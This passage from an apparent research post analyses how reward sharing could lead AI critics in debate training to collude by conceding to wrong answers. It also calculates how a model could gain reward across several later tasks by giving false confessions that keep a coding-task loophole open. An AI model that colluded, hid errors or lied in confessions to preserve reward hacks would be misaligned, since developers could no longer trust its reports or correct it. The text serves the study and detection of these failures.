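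If shared rewards caused the behaviour, an agent should sacrifice more when it expects the group to gain more, whether or not anyone asks. If the agents were following instructions, requests and pressure should matter more than the expected benefit. The incident doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because agents often received requests and saw possible benefits at the same time.

### What this means for debate and confessions

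None of these experiments shows debaters colluding. In the study by Piche and colleagues, the same kind of network became selfish or cooperative depending on whether it received its own score or the joint one. By that logic, debate training should teach the critic to attack. The DeepMind critics did attack, even when the answer was correct.

A model might still have learned to cooperate in earlier training with team rewards. As a critic, it might then concede to wrong answers, at least at first. Debate training can correct this if the critic sometimes objects, because successful objections earn more than concessions. But if every critic in a group concedes and the judge accepts the answer each time, all their rewards are 0, so their advantages are also 0 and training has nothing to reinforce. A developer could test for these concessions by asking the model separately whether an answer is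 correct, then counting how often it recognises an error but concedes as the critic. This test wouldn't expose a model that also hid the error when asked.

A false confession brings no joint gain within one episode, but it might over several. In the earlier coding task, a hack raises the chance of reward from 10% to 50%. Suppose that an honest confession leads the developer to close the loophole. With the acceptance rates used earlier, lying lowers the confession's expected reward by 0.4 but keeps the loophole open half the time, which adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the model's expected reward on each later task. A model that cared about its rewards on more than two later tasks would therefore earn more reward overall by lying.

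OpenAI's confession rule doesn't teach this kind of planning, so something else would have to make the model plan for later rewards. Pooling rewards across tasks during training could conceivably do this, but nobody has published an experiment that combines pooled rewards with confessions.
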